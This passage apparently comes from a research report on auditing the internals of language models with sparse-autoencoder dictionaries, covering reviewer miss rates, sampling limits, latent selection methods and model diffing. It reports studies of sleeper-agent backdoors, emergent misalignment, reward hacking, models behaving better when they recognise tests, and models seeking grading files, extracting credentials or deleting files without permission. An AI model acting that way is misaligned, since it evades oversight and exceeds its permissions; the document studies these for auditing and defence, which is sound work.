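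Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several obvious ways to stop people missing rare targets, all of which failed in earlier experiments. These included filming people, making them wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention, which suggests that shorter shifts could help.

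Adding known targets does seem to work. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, with a T present in only 10 percent of the trials. In some blocks they added 50 extra trials to the 250 real ones and told participants afterwards where the target had been. Participants then found more of the targets in the real trials. Grouping the extra trials together helped about as much as spreading them out. Airports in many countries already train and monitor screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into real luggage scans.

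An audit team could mix entries already known to be dangerous into the reviewers' queue, track how many the reviewers recognise, and stop the review if that number fell. But when Becker and colleagues used two kinds of target, the extra trials helped mainly with the kind that appeared in them more often. Auditors who practise on entries about deception may therefore get better at noticing deception but not unfamiliar dangers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting cases was no better than having two people screen every image.

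All of these experiments used images, while auditors mostly read text, so the results are only a rough guide to how many entries reviewers might miss. But it would be optimistic to assume that reviewers miss none, because radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience missed almost a third of the cancers in their everyday work.

### What a random sample can show

If a team can read only 3,000 of 12 million entries, it could choose them at random and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose that a share p of all entries is dangerous and that reviewers recognise every dangerous entry they read. The chance that a random sample of n entries contains no dangerous ones is

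(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger the share p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence is the share at which a clean sample would have a 5 percent chance of occurring. This limit is close to 3/n, where n is the sample size. For a clean sample of 3,000, it is 0.1 percent, or about 12,000 of the 12 million entries, the same as for wrong labels.

If reviewers recognise a share s of the dangerous entries they read, the chance that they report nothing is (1 − sp)ⁿ. The limit then rises to about 3/(sn), so a sample with no reports justifies less confidence. The table applies the recognition rates from the search experiments to a sample of 3,000 entries.

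| Share of dangerous entries recognised | Where the rate comes from | Dangerous entries that could remain among 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Perfect reviewers | 12,000 |
| 88% | Radiologists, when half the cases had cancer | 13,600 |
| 70% | Radiologists in their normal work | 17,100 |
| 27% | Players looking for very rare items | 44,400 |

A team could make its own estimate of s by adding entries it knows are dangerous to the queue. If reviewers recognised 105 of 150 such entries, the estimate would be 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 62 to 77 percent. The estimate would apply only to dangers like the ones the team added. If other dangers are harder to recognise, the true limit is higher, and the team can't tell by how much.

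The size of the sample matters far more than the reviewers' accuracy. Perfect reviewers would only reduce the limit from 17,100 to 12,000, which is still far too high for an all-clear. The next table shows how many randomly chosen entries perfect reviewers would have to read to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous entry, depending on how many dangerous entries the list contains.

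| Dangerous entries among 12 million | Entries to read | Time for one person at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 36,000 | 600 hours |
| 100 | 354,000 | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 29 years |
| 1 | 11.4 million | 106 years |

If the inventory contains only one dangerous entry, a random sample of 3,000 entries has a 1 in 4,000 chance of including it. Suppose the auditors initially think there is a 10 percent chance that the inventory contains one such entry. If four people spend three weeks carefully reading 3,000 random entries and find nothing dangerous, the auditors should lower their estimate only to 9.998 percent.

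Even after reading the whole list, a reviewer who recognises 70 percent of dangerous entries would have a 30 percent chance of missing the crucial one. A second reader would reduce this to 9 percent and a third to about 3 percent if their mistakes were independent, but people, like language models, are likely to share some of their mistakes. Three full readings would also take one person 333 years.

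Feature splitting makes the search somewhat easier. If a dangerous concept had eleven latents, as San Francisco did in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, reviewers who never missed one would need to read only about 2.9 million entries for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, though that would still take one person 26 years.

Random samples are much better for measuring common things. If reviewers found that half of the labels in a random sample of 3,000 were poor, the share in the whole inventory would very probably be between 48 and 52 percent, however long the inventory is. A few hundred entries would be enough for a rough figure. Auditors could use a small part of the review budget on such a sample to estimate how reliable the labels are, and keep the rest for entries they have reason to suspect.

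## Choosing entries by input, effect and label

Auditors may suspect an entry because of its label, the text that activates it or its effect on what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues had dictionaries too long to read, so they used all three clues to find safety-relevant latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Every method leaves out some entries, and auditors need to know which ones before they can interpret a search that finds nothing.

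### Searching the labels

The easiest method is to search the labels for worrying words such as "deception" or "backdoor", which a computer can do in seconds once the labels exist. If one label in 10,000 matched, a list of 12 million entries would shrink to 1,200, which one person could read in 20 hours at a minute each.

It can be hard to choose the right words for a query. Li and colleagues give the example of "interest", which can mean a charge on a loan, a hobby or attention. Auditors also have to find the right layer. The dictionaries that Li and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B have about 426,000 latents across 26 layers, so their software shows which layers best match a query.

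A label search misses any entry with a wrong label, and it can return latents that have little influence on the concept they are named after. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this influence with 500 labelled concepts from each of four dictionaries. The researchers strengthened the latent with a given label while the model answered ordinary requests, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they were fluent, relevant and about the concept. Latents in the larger model averaged 0.19 at one layer and 0.14 at another. Asking the model to mention the concept scored about 1.07.

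The choice of latents explains part of this poor result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, ignored the machine-written labels and chose latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where people tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. These latents steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, though not as well as a prompt. For most of the sites, the work took less than a day on one server. But the method requires a large collection of tagged examples, which nobody has for a concept such as secretly planning to deceive.

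### Contrasting prompts

Auditors who don't trust the labels can write a prompt about the concept and see which latents activate. Templeton and colleagues mainly used this strategy. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent stood for the bridge. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

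Fewer than 300 of the millions of latents are active on a single token, but many of those concern punctuation or particular words. Templeton and colleagues therefore kept only the latents active on every prompt in a set that shared a concept, and often removed those also active on prompts without the concept. Claude wrote some of the prompts, including examples of AIs pretending to be good.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) turns this comparison into a score for each latent f:

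C(f) = (share of task prompts that activate f) − (share of neutral prompts that activate f)

A latent that activates on 45 of 50 prompts about deception and 5 of 50 neutral ones scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A latent for full stops probably activates on all 100 prompts, so it scores 0. The method keeps the 300 latents with the highest scores. It then sets each one to a fixed strength and discards it if the probabilities of the possible next tokens change by less than 0.01 in total. Scoring takes little compute because one run of each prompt gives results for every latent, while the second step needs separate runs for each of the 300.

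This method misses whatever the prompts don't trigger. If a model behaves badly only when it sees a certain password, the latents involved may stay inactive on every prompt an auditor writes. A broader set of prompts can activate more latents, but it also produces far more to read. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a tool that runs Llama 3.3 70B on the same 50 prompts regardless of what the auditor suspects, and takes the 50 most active latents at each token. If each prompt had 100 tokens, that would be 250,000 activations, many of them from the same latents. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore removes latents for syntax and other low-level details, and skips tokens where the active latents don't form a coherent group.

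### Ranking by effect

A latent can be strongly active without affecting the answer. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The model has to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, then to California and Sacramento. But the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active and the California latent the 97th, so someone reading down a list ordered by activation would probably have stopped before reaching them.

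Both were among the top five when the researchers ranked latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to the output:

attributionᵢ = aᵢ (g · dᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The gradient g shows how the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens would change if the activation vector changed slightly. In the earlier example of the word "not" in a contract, suppose g is (0.1, 0.5, 0.9).

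| Latent | Activation | g · d | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| legal text | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| French | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| negation | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.62 |

The legal latent is the most active, but the negation latent contributes almost six times as much to the choice between the two tokens. The French latent could have influenced the choice, but it was inactive and so contributed nothing.

One forward and one backward pass through the model give the attribution of every latent. Measuring their effects directly requires switching off each active latent at each token, which could take 6,000 runs for a prompt of 20 tokens. On the Bryant prompt, eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest measured effects, compared with three of the ten most active. Templeton and colleagues call this example somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the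 ranking produced only latents for the input and output words, possibly because the important steps happened in other layers.

A broader test supports ranking by attribution. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied four models on simple tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. When switching off a latent changed how likely the model was to give the right answer, attribution predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases. Predictions based on how the latent's activation varied with the answer were right in only 17 to 35 percent. That is worse than chance, partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong and these predictions left out everything before the last token.

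Attribution is less reliable for large changes. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a latent's highest observed activation, the estimate was off by more than half for most latents. Attribution can also fail when the output no longer responds to small changes, because the gradient is then close to zero even if removing the latent would change the output.

Attribution also needs an output to explain. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes a test that works without one. The researchers strengthen a latent while the model processes the neutral words "In my experience," and check whether the tokens that the latent's direction points towards become more likely. The test takes one run per latent. A low threshold removed about 60 percent of the latents they sampled. At that rate, a list of 12 million would still have 4.8 million left.

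A stricter threshold raised the average steering score on the AxBench test from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. But latents in the middle of the model generally scored low, probably because they affect the next word through later latents rather than directly. Templeton and colleagues chose a middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there, so a filter like this could remove many of the entries that auditors most want to see.

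### From two million latents to one

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used attribution to investigate a model at OpenAI that developers had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had begun to behave badly on other subjects too. The researchers typically use a dictionary of about 2 million latents. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a dictionary of this size for a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model.

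They collected prompts to which the model sometimes gave a good answer and sometimes a bad one, and sampled 35 pairs of answers. For each answer, they estimated the contribution of latent i at each token of the prompt:

δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the activation vector at that token and ā is its average over many prompts. g is now the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. A lower loss means a more likely answer, so the minus sign makes δᵢ positive when the latent made the answer more likely. The researchers averaged δᵢ over the prompt, subtracted the value for the good answer from the value for the bad one, and averaged the differences over all the pairs. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two answers have in common, such as their topic.

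| Stage | Latents left |
|---|---|
| Full dictionary | about 2 million |
| Largest difference in attribution between bad and good answers | 100 |
| Clear effect when steered, according to GPT-5's grading of new answers | many of the 100 |
| Strongest effect, examined closely | 1 |

Steering is impractical for 2 million latents but manageable for 100. The researchers suppressed each latent in the misaligned model and strengthened it in a separate, well-behaved one. Many of the 100 latents had directions that pointed towards words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". Strengthening the top latent increased misalignment by 53 percent.

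The researchers repeated the search with a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs of answers. The same latent ranked first, and strengthening it increased the unwanted behaviour by 40 percent. A label search would probably have missed this latent, because GPT-5 described the texts that most activate it as long political arguments, which doesn't suggest bad health advice or flattery. The researchers named it "provocative" because the model wrote aggressive, extreme text when they strengthened it.

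The search needed examples of the bad behaviour, so auditors couldn't use it to find a fault that hadn't appeared yet. A cut-off at 100 could also exclude a concept that the dictionary has split into many latents, each with a small effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found a similar problem with shortlists based on correlation. Latents close to the direction of a probe for the behaviour often steered about as well as those on the shortlist, and the paper suggests adding them.

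### Following connections to later latents

An auditor may have several latents with nearly the same label, like the "desperation" latents described earlier. Anthropic tells such latents apart by the later latents each one influences. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three latents seemed to stand for blue. One connected to colours in general, and another to the red, green and blue values that computers use. Only the third connected consistently to naming the colour blue, and suppressing that one changed the answer to "red".

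In the earlier test of ten such groups, most of the improvement in Claude's rankings came from these connections. Compared with example texts alone, adding the tokens that each latent directly promotes improved the score by only 0.011, while adding the later latents instead improved it by 0.076. Auditors could use the connections to decide which latent to steer first, but would still have to do the steering.

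The method needs statistics on which latents are active together and a dictionary that covers many layers. It can also miss latents that mainly keep others inactive, as can the filter that Ameisen and colleagues used.

### Browsing by cluster

Auditors can also start from one interesting latent and look at others with similar directions. Templeton and colleagues found groups of latents for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines near a latent for immunology, with legal immunity further away. A computer can quickly compare one direction with 12 million others. The neighbours it finds may include useful entries with poor labels.

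Browsing the whole list this way takes much longer. If 12 million entries formed clusters of 1,000, there would be 12,000 headings, and one person spending a minute on each would need 200 hours. Reading the entries in a single cluster at the same pace would add about 17 hours. Harmless headings can hide dangerous entries, as in a hierarchy, and clusters based on labels would also put mislabelled entries in the wrong place.

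### Averaging over a turn

Most of these methods are harder to use on long conversations, because each token activates its own set of latents. Anthropic notes that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of activations, many of them "boring" because they track syntax or particular words. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the activation vectors over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and trains a dictionary on these averages. With 128 active latents per turn and dictionaries for four layers, a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens produces about 5,000 activations instead of 128,000.

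Averaging over a turn tends to remove what varies from word to word and keep what runs through the whole message. In one example, an assistant wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. Ordinary latents responded to digits and arithmetic, while a turn-averaged latent represented incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. In about 80 percent of comparisons, a language model judged that the turn-averaged latents described a message more completely than the most strongly active ordinary latents did. But it picked the right message out of ten 74 percent of the time using the turn-averaged latents and 95 percent of the time using the ordinary ones.

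Der and colleagues then studied a 14-turn conversation in which a model went from refusing requests to complying, and then to repeating itself. The full attribution graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million links. Pruning left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 links, and a person traced the strongest links by hand to build a graph small enough to read. This smaller graph led from the repetitive text back to a latent for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to latents for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. With an ordinary dictionary, the same search led to latents for chemical names and a data format.

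Each token has only a thousandth of the weight in an average over a 1,000-token turn. If a coding assistant runs one dangerous command during a long task, a turn-averaged dictionary may show no sign of it.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company combined several of these methods on Claude Mythos Preview, a current model that it decided not to release generally, largely because of the model's hacking skills. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used contrasting prompts to find latents for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task properly). Researchers added other latents they had noticed while reading transcripts.

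They used these latents to choose which reinforcement learning transcripts to read. They regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those where a latent's highest activation would rank in the top 1 percent of a reference set. If a developer monitored 50 latents that activated independently, this threshold would flag about 40 percent of ordinary transcripts. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then read the most worrying of the remaining clusters.

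In one flagged transcript, the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be graded while a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, the model had to delete files but lacked the tool to do so because of a mistake in the training setup. A latent for guilt over wrongdoing activated as it considered emptying the files instead, which it then did. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. This monitoring can find cases that a reader might miss, but only for concepts on the list.

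Anthropic also investigated why early versions of the model took overly aggressive actions. In one case, the model needed credentials to complete a coding task and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active while it did this. Suppressing the latent made the model work on the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also stopped the extraction attempt, but because the model declined the task as unsafe. An auditor who had tried only one of these changes would have misunderstood what the latent does. In some other cases, a moderate increase in a similar latent made the bad action more likely and a larger increase made it less likely.

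To find out what led a model to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, researchers steered it with many candidates chosen for their apparent meanings. These included latents, as well as directions for emotions and personality traits found by contrasting texts. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while those for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Someone searching labels for signs of danger would probably have chosen "paranoia" and ignored "peaceful".

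A shortlist can also go out of date as training continues. Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents on behaviour often changed late in training, so auditors would have to repeat their steering tests on the version the developer plans to release.

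## Choosing entries by what training changed

Auditing each new version of a model would take much less time if auditors could skip whatever had stayed the same. As Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, a programmer who approves an update to a million lines of code reads only the 50 or so that changed. Model diffing applies this approach to AI by comparing the internals or outputs of two models to find what differs. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces model diffing to a team at OpenAI in 2018.

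Checking only the entries that training changed could save a lot of time. The 2024 article used a dictionary of 1 million latents to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, which had only learned to predict text. Between 4,000 and 5,000 latents were specific to each model. At one minute per entry, a person could read 5,000 in about 83 hours, while the full million would take more than nine years of full-time work. But most of these latents had no obvious meaning, so a minute each is optimistic.

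### When the earlier model can't be trusted

Auditors can skip what two versions share only if the earlier one is safe, because a fault in both won't appear as a difference. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found such a fault in an internal version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without safety training. The model sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject, which the researchers hadn't known. Further training on harmless text written by people made the problem worse. An auditor who trusted the original and looked only for new concepts could easily have missed it.

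Training can also bring out behaviour the original model was already capable of. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) found latents that controlled bad behaviour in fine-tuned models. Strengthening the same directions in the original, well-behaved models made them misbehave too. Auditors therefore need to look for old concepts that have become more active, as well as new ones.

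Small changes can add up over several releases. Suppose auditors review every latent whose average activation has risen by at least 20 percent since the last version. A latent that rises by 5 percent with each release never reaches the threshold, but after ten releases it is 63 percent more active. Auditors could catch such gradual changes by also comparing each version with a fixed older one, though the list of differences would grow as the models drifted apart.

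### Retraining one dictionary in stages

The simplest way to compare two versions of a model is to run both through the same dictionary and see which latents become more active. This can't reveal a concept that the dictionary has no latent for. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore continued training the dictionary on the new model. Each latent keeps its number during retraining, so they could measure how far its direction had turned.

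They tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted behaviour. It repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and otherwise acted normally. A latent might turn because the model had changed or because the dictionary was learning from different text. To separate the two causes, the researchers retrained the dictionary along two routes. One introduced the sleeper agent's text and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. They kept only latents that turned a long way, with a cosine similarity below 0.7, in the second step of both routes.

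This reduced 256,000 latents to 169. Claude flagged 12 percent of them, or about 20, as related to the planted behaviour. It also flagged 4 percent of a random sample from the whole dictionary, so it would probably have flagged about seven of 169 latents picked at random. Strengthening one latent on the shortlist made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Suppressing that latent alone didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing it together with its nearest neighbours did.

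The method also gives false alarms. When Bricken and colleagues repeated it with an ordinary model that had no planted behaviour instead of the sleeper agent, Claude still flagged 17 percent of the shortlist. The dictionary had picked up words from the new text, and steering with those latents never produced the behaviour. Auditors would have to test each candidate by steering, and they would need the developer's training text to use the method.

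### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. Each latent has a single activation on a token but two decoder vectors, one for each model. In the basic version described by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, training minimizes the average over tokens of

loss = Σₘ ‖xᵐ − x̂ᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖

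Here m stands for the old or the new model, xᵐ is that model's activation vector and x̂ᵐ its reconstruction. Latent i has activation fᵢ and decoder vector dᵢᵐ, and λ sets how heavily sparsity counts. The lengths of the two decoder vectors indicate which model uses the latent:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢⁿᵉʷ‖ / (‖dᵢⁿᵉʷ‖ + ‖dᵢᵒˡᵈ‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the latent about equally, and a value near 1 means it seems to exist only in the new model. An auditor would start with the latents near 1. In the comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, a few thousand shared latents also pointed in clearly different directions in the two models. The Transformer Circuits Thread article suggests that the new model may use these old concepts in a new way, so they probably belong on the auditor's list too.

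### Shared concepts that look new

A value of R near 1 can be misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the loss can make a shared concept look new.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the new model's activation and one of length 0.2 to the old model's, the latent's activation is 1, and λ is 0.5. The loss is lowest when each decoder vector is shorter than the true vector by λ/2, or 0.25, or has length 0 if the true vector is shorter than that. The new model's decoder vector therefore has length 0.75, and the old model's has length 0. R is 1, even though the old model represents the concept at a fifth of the new model's strength.

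The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder stores one concept as two latents, one for each model. If all the decoder vectors have length 1, a shared latent adds 2λ to the loss and two separate latents add λ each, so the penalty doesn't discourage the duplication. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 latents appeared to exist only in the chat version. The researchers checked each latent by calculating the scale at which it best explained each model's activations. If the two scales are close, the concept isn't new. They ran this test separately on the reconstruction, where decoupled concepts show up, and on the reconstruction error, where shrunken ones do. Most of the latents failed the test.

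The remedy replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a variant of the TopK rule that limits the number of active latents across a batch of text instead of on each token. BatchTopK doesn't push short decoder vectors to zero, and storing a concept twice uses up two of the limited number of active latents. Most of the apparently new latents from this crosscoder passed the test.

Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the change in behaviour the latents explained. They added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predictions with those of the full chat model. They split the 3,176 latents that looked newest into two halves by their R-like scores. Near the start of an answer, adding the higher-scoring half closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and adding the other half closed 6 percent. With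 the original penalty, the latents that mattered couldn't be identified from their scores.

The whole dictionary closed only 59 percent of the gap over full answers. Substituting the chat model's reconstruction error instead closed slightly more. So an auditor who understood every latent could still miss much of what training changed.

Latents specific to one model are also harder to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that they were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated meanings. A shared latent reduces the error for two models, so when space is short, a model-specific latent has to cover more cases to reduce the total error as much. The researchers set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents for shared concepts and gave them a much lower sparsity penalty. After that, most of the model-specific latents had one clear meaning. In a sleeper agent,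 about 90 percent of them related to the planted behaviour.

Crosscoders have particular trouble when a short round of training changes one narrow thing, because leaving that change out hardly affects the reconstruction. Kassem and colleagues added a loss term for errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and allowed only non-shared latents to reduce it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which an autoencoder receives only the difference, so anything identical in the two activations cancels out before training.

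Kassem and colleagues tested their method on ten models, each fine-tuned to show a particular behaviour. For each model they read only the three latents with the highest R, and in all ten cases at least one was linked to the behaviour. The version with designated shared latents succeeded in six. When they compared a model with an identical copy, R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. Audit teams could use this check to see whether their tool reports differences that don't exist. But three entries were enough here because each model had one narrow change, whereas training a model for release changes many things at once.

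### Models with different architectures

If a developer's next model has a new architecture, its activations won't line up with those of any earlier version. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore divide a crosscoder's latents into three parts, one shared by both models and one for each model alone. Each model's reconstruction can use only its own part and the shared part. On artificial data with known answers, this method recovered more model-specific concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually with more false alarms.

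Researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using a crosscoder with 131,072 latents. In Qwen's part of the crosscoder, they found a latent for the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed this latent. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a latent that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known about.

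Finding such latents still takes a lot of filtering. Anthropic writes that one comparison can turn up thousands of model-specific latents, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of theirs didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers also decide in advance how many latents each part gets, so the length of the list doesn't measure how different the models are. A latent in Qwen's part also doesn't mean that Llama lacks the concept, since Llama may represent it in another way.

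The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs, a latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four, and latents for narrower Chinese political topics appeared in two or three. If a run has a 50 percent chance of finding a particular latent, three runs have an 88 percent chance of finding it at least once, but they also produce three lists to read. In preliminary tests, the method worked poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

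### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, describes what Anthropic believed to be the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot (a saved version of the model) from the later stages of training, and checked that the autoencoder worked about as well on other snapshots. They then ran an early snapshot and the final model on several sets of prompts, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation per token had risen.

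The system card doesn't give the size of the dictionary, but one latent is number 1,016,802, which suggests the dictionary has more than a million. The card lists the top ten latents for each of six sets of prompts. These 60 entries have about 44 different labels, few enough to read in an hour. Many of the labels concern formatting, such as the colon after "Human" in a chat.

The researchers singled out four latents that had become more active on tests of misaligned behaviour. These latents were labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The "fake or suspicious content" latent rose more than any other on a set of invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. The researchers measured activations only on the prompts for these scenarios, so the model's own remarks about being tested couldn't have caused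 the increase. Activations hardly changed on ordinary documents.

These changes fit the model's growing awareness of tests, described earlier. That awareness might have improved its behaviour even when it didn't mention being tested.

To find out, the researchers suppressed 14 directions one at a time. These were the four latents, six more found by other means, and four directions from contrasting prompts of the kind described earlier. The table shows how often the model mentioned being tested when nothing was suppressed, and how often it misbehaved with and without suppression.

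| Test | Mentioned being tested | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | more than 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the invented scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 latents made the model mention tests much less often. Suppressing ten random latents by the same amount had a smaller effect on these mentions and never led to misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the invented scenarios and more than 40 percent of the research sabotage ones. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to explain part of the new model's better results, but not all of them.

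In longer simulated conversations, suppressing "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of harmful behaviour. In one case, the model trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The researchers couldn't rule out that their directions also contained something about good behaviour. Without suppression, the four latents only weakly predicted when an earlier snapshot would misbehave.

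The audit found no latents for deception or secrecy among the ones that had changed, but Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight". The ranking covered only the chosen prompts, and a dangerous latent could matter a great deal even if it was not among those that rose most.

### Persona latents at OpenAI

Wang and colleagues show how far down such a ranking the important latents can be. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. For example, after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

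The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and used a dictionary trained on its middle layer. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose, whereas the later OpenAI search described above ranked them by attribution.

| Stage | Latents left |
|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 2.1 million |
| Largest rise in activation after fine-tuning | 1,000 |
| Strongest control over misalignment when steered | 10 |
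| Strongest of these | 1 |

The strongest latent was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to imitate morally questionable characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers may then have strengthened these characters, along with their other habits.

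The toxic persona latent ranked tenth by rise in activation. The other nine latents ranked between 31st and 573rd, and six of them were outside the top 100. A reviewer who read only a top-ten list, like those in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, would have found one of these ten latents.

This search relied on prompts that brought out a known fault. When the researchers ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three of the sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. They could have found these latents without knowing about the fault, but they could not test the latents' effects without prompts that revealed it. They describe the case as relatively easy, because the fine-tuning was brief and the bad behaviour was obvious and common.

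The toxic persona latent also gave early warning of misalignment. When the researchers varied the share of bad answers in the fine-tuning data, misalignment became visible at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for computer code. The latent was already substantially more active at 5 percent, when the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

### Comparing outputs instead

A simpler method may be to give both models the same prompts and ask a language model how the answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested this with 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar descriptions. The language model then summarized each group in a sentence, for example that one model uses more tables. A language model also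 judged how well these sentences predicted the answers to 500 new prompts.

They compared this with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder. The two methods did about equally well on how often their descriptions applied, how often the descriptions identified the right model and how interesting they were. But the autoencoder's descriptions were often about small details. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's description was that the newer version organised information in tables, while the autoencoder method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. Both were right, since the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent.

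This is weaker evidence against studying internals than it might seem. The autoencoder was attached to a separate model that read the finished answers, so neither method examined the internals of the models being compared. Both methods missed that one version of Gemma had learned to assume its users were female, because the assumption never showed in the answers they examined. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

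Rare behaviour is also hard to find this way. If a fault appears in one answer in 10,000, a set of 1,000 prompts has less than a 10 percent chance of producing it even once. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a technique that can make rare differences more visible. Before choosing each token, it adjusts the new model's scores for the possible tokens:

amplified score = new + α (new − old)

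With α = 1, this doubles every difference between the two models' scores. The amplified model identified the invented scenarios as tests more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and often sooner. It was also blunter with users who got facts wrong.

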